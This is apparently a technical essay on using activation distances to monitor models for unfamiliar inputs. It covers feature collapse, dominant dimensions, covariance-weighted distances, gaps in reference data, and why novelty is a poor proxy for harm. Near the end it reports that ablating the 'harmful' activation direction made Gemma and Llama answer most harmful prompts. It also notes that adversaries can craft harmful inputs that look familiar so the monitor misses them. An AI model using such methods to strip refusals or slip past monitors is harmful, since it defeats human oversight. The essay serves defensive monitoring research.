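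The constraint also forces the network to encode differences it doesn't need, such as those between the pixels of two dog photographs. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that forcing a digit classifier to encode colour lowered its performance on coloured digits. The paper also tested training networks to reconstruct their inputs instead, but some features still collapsed completely.

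An engineer can check for collapse by comparing the scores of normal inputs with those of known unfamiliar ones. As *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains, if the two sets of scores don't overlap, none of those unfamiliar inputs has collapsed onto a normal one. Overlap doesn't prove collapse, because different activations can have the same score. Retraining a network to fix a collapse takes much more work than attaching a library to a finished one, and someone who monitors another company's language model usually can't retrain it.

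### Strong features and weak ones

Even if the activation contains the relevant difference, that difference may barely change the distance. Suppose an activation has length 1 and one feature carries 1% of its squared length, so its component along that feature's direction has length 0.1. If the nearest exemplar also has length 1 and the same component, the feature contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to their cosine similarity. Replacing it with a feature that the exemplar lacks therefore lowers the similarity by only 0.01, for example from 0.30 to 0.29. Replacing a feature that carries 25% of the squared length would lower it by 0.25.

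Ordinary variation can hide such a small change. If the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shift of 0.01 gives an AUROC of only 0.56. A classifier trained to recognise this one feature would do better, because it could ignore the other 99% of the squared length. But an engineer would have to decide that the feature matters before training the classifier.

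The strongest components of an activation may also have little to do with its meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four older language models whose activations have 768 numbers. In the later layers, one to five of these numbers dominated both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance. In the second-to-last layer of one model, XLNet, a single number accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the same layer of another model, BERT, removing one number changed the similarities so much that the new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

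The numbers that dominated similarity between activations were strongly related to a token's position in the text and to punctuation. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual numbers to zero and found that the dominant ones were not those that most affected the models' predictions. A monitor using a distance dominated by such numbers could raise an alarm because of a token's position.

Centring, which Rumbelow uses, removes a number's large average value, but a number that varies widely around zero will still dominate the distance.

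### What better distances cost

The simplest remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each number's average and divides by its standard deviation. If one number typically varies by 100 and another by 1, the first typically contributes 10,000 times as much to the squared distance before standardisation, and the same amount afterwards. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardisation brought cosine similarity closer to people's judgements of how similar words are. However, it also gives a number that varies only because of noise as much weight as an informative one.

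A covariance-weighted distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, needs more reference data and magnifies deviations in all directions where normal activations vary little, even irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in four ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and in the one network they examined, the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made other collections harder to detect.

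A more accurate description of the normal data can make detection worse. For one of the classifiers, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that has equal spread in every direction. The fit to the normal activations got worse, but detection improved at each step. An engineer therefore can't choose a distance just by how well it describes the reference data. Rumbelow has not yet compared her cosine distance with a covariance-weighted one.

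With a smaller novelty threshold, the library can store activations that differ only slightly as separate exemplars. Suppose two activations differ only in a feature that accounts for 1% of their squared length. Their cosine distance is 0.01, or about 8 degrees, so the program stores both only if the threshold is smaller than that. One of Rumbelow's libraries already needed 5,796 exemplars at 77 degrees. At 8 degrees, the program might have to store most of the activations it reads.

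A finer threshold also does not give the weak feature more weight in the distance. It helps only if the reference data contain activations that match the new input in every stronger feature, leaving the weak feature as the main difference. That could take an enormous amount of data.

### Distances in many dimensions

Random points become more equally spaced as the number of dimensions grows. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. In 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25 and none is below 20.

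The pattern arises because the average distance grows with the number of dimensions, while its standard deviation stays close to 1. Each dimension adds 2 to the squared distance on average, so in 300 dimensions the typical distance is about √600, or 24.5. The standard deviation is only 4% of that, so a little noise can change which point is nearest. In three dimensions, where the average distance is about 2.3, it is roughly 40%. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same decline for several other kinds of random data, and a similar effect for cosine similarity.

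*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on data with many dimensions, although they would be reduced to guessing if all points were equally far apart. Real data are less affected by this concentration of distances because they tend to lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, as *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) also emphasises.

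Small relative differences in distance can still be reliable. Suppose the 300-dimensional data form two clusters whose centres are 10 apart. Two points are typically √600, or 24.5, apart if they are in the same cluster and √700, or 26.5, apart if they are in different clusters. The second distance is only 8% larger, but the gap of 2 is about twice the standard deviation of the distances, and comparing a point with many stored points makes the right cluster clearer still. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues more generally that the nearest neighbours can be the right ones even when noise accounts for most of the distance.

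A few strong but irrelevant features are therefore a more serious objection than a large number of dimensions. Researchers have to test whether the remaining differences reflect novelty in each network. The evidence that they do is weak for Rumbelow's libraries, because random tokens were only slightly farther from the exemplars than ordinary text was.

### Gaps and errors in the reference data

Someone who writes in a language missing from the reference data could trigger an alarm with every message. The distance is accurate, but it reflects a gap in the collected data rather than anything odd about the message. If the system refuses flagged prompts, this person gets no useful answers, yet the overall false alarm rate may barely change. New customers and new products can cause the same problem.

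Engineers can look for such gaps by calculating a separate false alarm rate for each language, country or type of customer, and can then add data for the groups with high rates. This only reveals gaps in the groups they test.

Adding data also adds errors. If one passage in 100,000 is garbled, a reference set of 118,000 passages contains about one garbled passage, and a set ten times as large contains about 12. The storage rule tends to keep all the garbled passages, and each one can make similar garbling look normal.

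Outliers in the reference data can also raise the distance threshold for rejecting an input. The two-stage system in *Domain Feature Collapse* rejects an image as coming from another domain if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the training images. This threshold was about 0.47 for tissue slides, but often around 1.78 for a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop. With the rock collection, the system's FPR95 on images from other domains was 52.5%. Lowering the cut-off from 99% to 98% reduced the FPR95 to 27.9%, but the filter then rejects about 2% of normal images instead of 1%.

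*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes a different correction, which moves extreme stored activations closer to the centre of the training data, and reports that this improves several distance-based methods. But the correction depends only on how extreme an activation is, so it would treat a rare but valid input, such as a barred seven, the same as a corrupted file. A person can look at the inputs behind the least-used exemplars and delete only the faulty ones, if there are few enough to check.

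### Novelty and harm

Even a perfect measure of novelty would make mistakes if it were used to detect harm. It would flag a harmless recipe written in a language the library doesn't cover, and it would miss a request for a malicious program if the library already contained many requests like it.

Li and colleagues argue that distance doesn't even answer the narrower question of whether an input came from a different source. That depends on how likely the input is under the other source as well as the normal one. Suppose normal inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the two densities at *x* is

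*p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | normal) = exp(2*x* − 2).

At *x* = 2 the ratio is about 7.4, and at *x* = −2 it is about 0.0025. These two values of *x* are equally far from the centre of the normal data, so they get the same distance score, although *x* = 2 is much stronger evidence of an unfamiliar source. Ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by *x* gives 0.921, but an engineer can do that only if they know in advance which side the unfamiliar inputs will come from.

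This is a good reason not to read a distance as the probability that an input is unfamiliar. Distance is still useful, because 0.855 is far better than chance and most engineers don't know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

Flagging an unfamiliar input may also be the wrong response. Li and colleagues give the example of medical images from a new hospital, which a good network should classify correctly rather than reject. Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at this. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers, it became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on familiar objects with an altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

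An activation can be unusual without causing a mistake. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) connected one layer of an image classifier to a different layer through a simple adapter trained for accuracy. The adapter often produced activations that a detector rated as strongly out-of-distribution, yet the rest of the network still classified the images well. Because the adapter created these activations artificially, the result doesn't show how often ordinary inputs produce unusual activations that the network still classifies correctly.

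Novelty scores can also fail to track a network's performance. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested methods that estimate uncertainty from hidden activations, including some that preserve distances, in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. The methods detected OOD inputs well, but when the researchers gradually changed the images, the scores tracked the networks' performance poorly.

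Familiar harmful inputs are the harder problem because they raise no alarm, as Rumbelow's harmful prompts showed. The models relied on the difference between the harmful and benign regions. At layer 14, she replaced the part of each activation that lay along the harmful regions' means with the benign regions' average. Gemma then answered 28 of 32 harmful prompts, and Llama answered 29 of them. Without the change, neither model had answered any.

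These objections are much weaker if a high score is only a reason to review an input. A reviewer can compare the input with the nearest stored one and decide whether the alarm came from a gap in the data, a broken sensor, an attack or a harmless novelty. A false alarm then causes a delay instead of a refusal, as long as such alarms are rare enough for people to check.

Review does not catch harmful inputs with low scores, and an adversary may search for harmful inputs that look familiar. Checks for known kinds of harm therefore have to run on every input, including those that closely match an exemplar.
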